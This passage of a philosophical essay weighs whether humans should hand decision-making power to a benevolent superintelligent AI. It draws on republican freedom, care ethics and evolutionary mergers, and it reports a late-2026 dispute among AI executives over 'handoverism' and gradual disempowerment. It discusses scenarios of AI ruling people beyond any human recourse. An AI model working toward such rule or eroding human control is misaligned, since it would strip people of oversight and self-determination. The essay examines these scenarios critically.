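Pettit accepts some kinds of power over other people. In one of his examples, you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and ask her to return it only at a day's notice. If she refuses you a drink that evening, she interferes with your choice but does not dominate you, because she is following your instructions and you can take the key back. People could give AI a great deal of power on such terms. But agreeing at the start would not be enough, because Pettit thinks people subject to a power must be able to contest it effectively for as long as it lasts.

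Thomas Simpson objected in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that this sets the standard too high. Enough of your neighbours could always band together and overpower you, so on Pettit's account nobody has ever been free. The objection is awkward for the theory in general, but it has less force here because neighbours would have to find one another, agree and act before anyone stopped them, while a single AI system that already runs the courts and the power stations would not need to.

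Another reply is that a power matters only if someone might misuse it. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned (that it wanted what is good for them), he would rather let it choose humanity's direction. Teslo fairly asks how anyone could ever establish that, so the practical danger remains. If people somehow could be certain, only the loss of standing would remain, and they would have to weigh it against what they gained. About 60 million people die each year. If AI rule prevented most of those deaths, many people would accept it, and it is hard to call them irrational.

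### Dependence in ordinary life

People already depend on systems they do not control. Someone with type 1 diabetes dies without insulin, which almost nobody can make at home, and a large city would be in serious trouble within days if its water and power failed. Few people think this makes modern life a kind of captivity, so dependence alone cannot be what is wrong with the imagined future.

Present-day dependence differs from dependence on an AI because humans hold the power. Insulin comes from several companies whose staff and regulators are human and need things from other people. In a democracy, voters can replace the government that regulates these companies. But billions of people live under governments they cannot vote out, and some of those governments are cruel. For them, a kind AI might be an improvement in every respect except that it could be harder to remove, since dictators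 die and some have been overthrown.

Care ethics offers a different reason to doubt the value placed on independence. This school of moral philosophy starts from the relation between people who need care and people who give it. Eva Feder Kittay wrote *Love's Labor* (1999) partly about her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and needs help with nearly everything, but whose worth doesn't depend on what she can do for herself. Everyone starts life dependent and most people end it that way, so Kittay argues that a theory of justice designed for independent adults leaves out part of every life, as well as the people, mostly women, who provide care.

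If Kittay is right, and she is persuasive on this point, the people of 2200 would matter as much as anyone now alive. It would be wrong to call them degenerate or to care less about what happened to them. But becoming like them could still be a loss, just as a person who loses the use of both hands suffers a misfortune while having the same worth as before.

Kittay and Pettit would probably disagree about whether the AI dominates anyone. Kittay accepts that a carer has far more power than the person in her care, but holds that this becomes domination only when she uses the power against that person's interests and without good reason. By that standard a kind AI dominates nobody. But the carers Kittay has in mind need support from other people, and a relative, a doctor or a court can step in when they fail, while nobody could step in against the AI of 2200.

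### Stable wholes and the good of their parts

Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey proposed that people and AI might merge into one evolutionary individual. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg said such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many great transitions in evolution involved a loss of autonomy and eventually produced more complex and stable forms of organisation.

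This is correct as history, since free-living cells became bodies and solitary insects became colonies. But a whole can be stable without being good for its parts. Hundreds of billions of cells in a human body die every day, and the body stays healthy partly because they do. In autumn, honeybee workers drive the drones out of the hive to starve, which helps the colony survive the winter. There is no good reason to think that a cell can suffer, and it is less clear whether a drone can. People certainly can, so a merger could succeed by every evolutionary measure and still be terrible for the people inside it.

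The merged being could have a rich life of its own, but the people who lost out would not be the ones to enjoy it. A utilitarian, who adds up good and bad across everyone, could still accept that this life made up for what people lost. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons, and his objection applies here.

Some mergers in human history were good for their members. As European states took over the punishment of crime, people gave up private revenge, and historians estimate that homicide rates in western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. The same states also conscripted their subjects and sent them to die in wars. Many subjects later won courts and votes that gave them some control over the state, which no cell has over a body. Hochberg's examples show that losing autonomy need not end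 in ruin, and he claimed little more than that, but they don't show whether people would live well afterwards.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives publicly argued about a version of this question in late November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees think that humanity will hand over authority safely, and in many cases should. The reasoning, similar to the argument for self-driving cars, is that once AI can demonstrably make better decisions than people, refusing to let it do so causes deaths.

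The report linked this view to past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

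Amodei rejected the view the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his post calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, writing that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

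Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei thinks handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea". His view is mixed on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, since doing so could save lives. He also said society may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI, and to slow some uses so that workers can adapt.

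Other executives had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk was less hopeful. He repeated his long-held view that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, though he also supports linking brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage.

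Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using human control as a slogan "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him on that point.

Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judged that the denial matched everything else he knew Amodei had said publicly. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other company leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic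 chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks mostly concern particular kinds of decision, so they are compatible with what he wrote in November, but they show how broadly he might define a task.

The line between governing and completing tasks is clear in extreme cases but blurry in between. Drafting a tax law is a task, and so is setting a hospital's budget. If AI did all such work and people only approved the results, they would govern only in name. This is close to the danger that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could still vote, but on matters they couldn't judge. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny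 Conception of Democracy* that Amodei's appeal to democracy comes too late, because nobody voted to build machines that replace people.

Many people in the AI industry seem to expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a Harvard lecture in which he said that people share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and urged his audience to reject the consensus. A developer at a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying.

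On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed an alternative in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they both signed. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while OpenAI goes on building smarter AI. Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of systems much more intelligent than they are. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and is less likely to end badly than one.
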